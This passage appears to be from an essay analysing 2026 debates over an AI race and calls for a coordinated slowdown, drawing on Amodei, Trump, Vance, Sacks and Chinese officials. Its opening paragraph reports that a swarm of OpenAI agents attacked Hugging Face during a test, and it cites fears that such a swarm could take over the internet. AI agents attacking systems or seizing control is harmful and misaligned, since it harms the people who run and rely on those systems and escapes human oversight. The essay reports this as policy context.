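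China was still in the race. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was getting much better at building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His estimate of the danger had risen, and in Grace's example that is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

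Amodei blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom" that made the risks worse. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This went further than its position in June, when it argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026).

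Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), Altman did not want capabilities to "get ahead of alignment and monitoring" and said companies could begin without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition law. His chief scientist had already said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

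On Sunday a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). A later version of that story, reposted by Corky (2026) in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, quotes him as promising that "Destructive Forces" would not stop AI.

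So Trump's account did have villains with a plan. Unlike Moloch, they were people and wanted AI to go slower, though Trump did not name them. His vice president, JD Vance, was suspicious of the companies. He found it strange that they were begging the government to regulate them and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse". Grace had used the same image for AI itself, as a prize that might destroy whoever brings it home.

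Each speaker had a different contest in mind.

| Speaker | Who is racing | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The United States against China and everyone else | Stay ahead |
| Amodei | AI companies, and democracies against authoritarian states | Slow down together while keeping advanced chips from China |
| Coxon, who had just left Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, with a danger of "the same race with China" | Slow down by mutual agreement, including with China |

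Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes another race, in which a few companies compete for market share and investors' money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning this race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. In his account, the government sets the rules of the race rather than competing in it.

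David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied to the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, the easiest way to avoid it was "for you to agree not to build it". The goddess in Alexander's essay gives much the same advice, which could work in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, the companies might have had a legal problem, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Amodei had asked for an exemption for this reason. Stanciuc also used the race framing as plain description, referring in passing to the models "the United States is racing China with".

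### What would winning mean?

"Whoever wins AI wins" leaves the prize undefined. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a slightly better model would let one country dominate another, because factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

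A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion raised a different doubt, noting that atomic bombs were dropped in war only when a single country had them. Once others had them too, using one became far more dangerous for the attacker. By this reasoning, a clear winner could make the world less safe. The comparison is imperfect, because a rival's nuclear weapons deter an attack, while a rival's badly controlled AI adds another source of accidents.

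Amodei wanted a lead because it would leave time for safety work. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety and still be in front. A country level with its rival would have no lead to use this way. Both he and Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei wanted to use part of the lead for safety, while Trump, at least in these remarks, wanted to keep all of it. Someone who fully accepts the race metaphor could agree with either of them.

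Amodei has also pointed out that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He prefers holding China back through export controls, which spare the United States from speeding up. But China's officials and researchers complain about these controls most, and his third step needs China's cooperation.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, who said Amodei wanted China's help to slow AI down while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, thought part of the problem was how people describe AI. Once people say that a technology will decide national security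 and the future of civilisation, he argued, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Liu's remark is a clear account of how race talk might lower trust, and it comes from China, the country whose trust is in question. But it is weak evidence that the talk did lower trust. A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, and Chinese officials may have been reacting more to the chip controls than to Amodei's words. They would probably have objected to the controls however politely he had described them. China's foreign ministry also did not endorse a slowdown. Its spokesman responded to the calls for one by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition".

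Governments' next actions did not match their rhetoric very well. Before the end of September, Trump had signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that month, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a November essay, where he also called a pause infeasible and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first.
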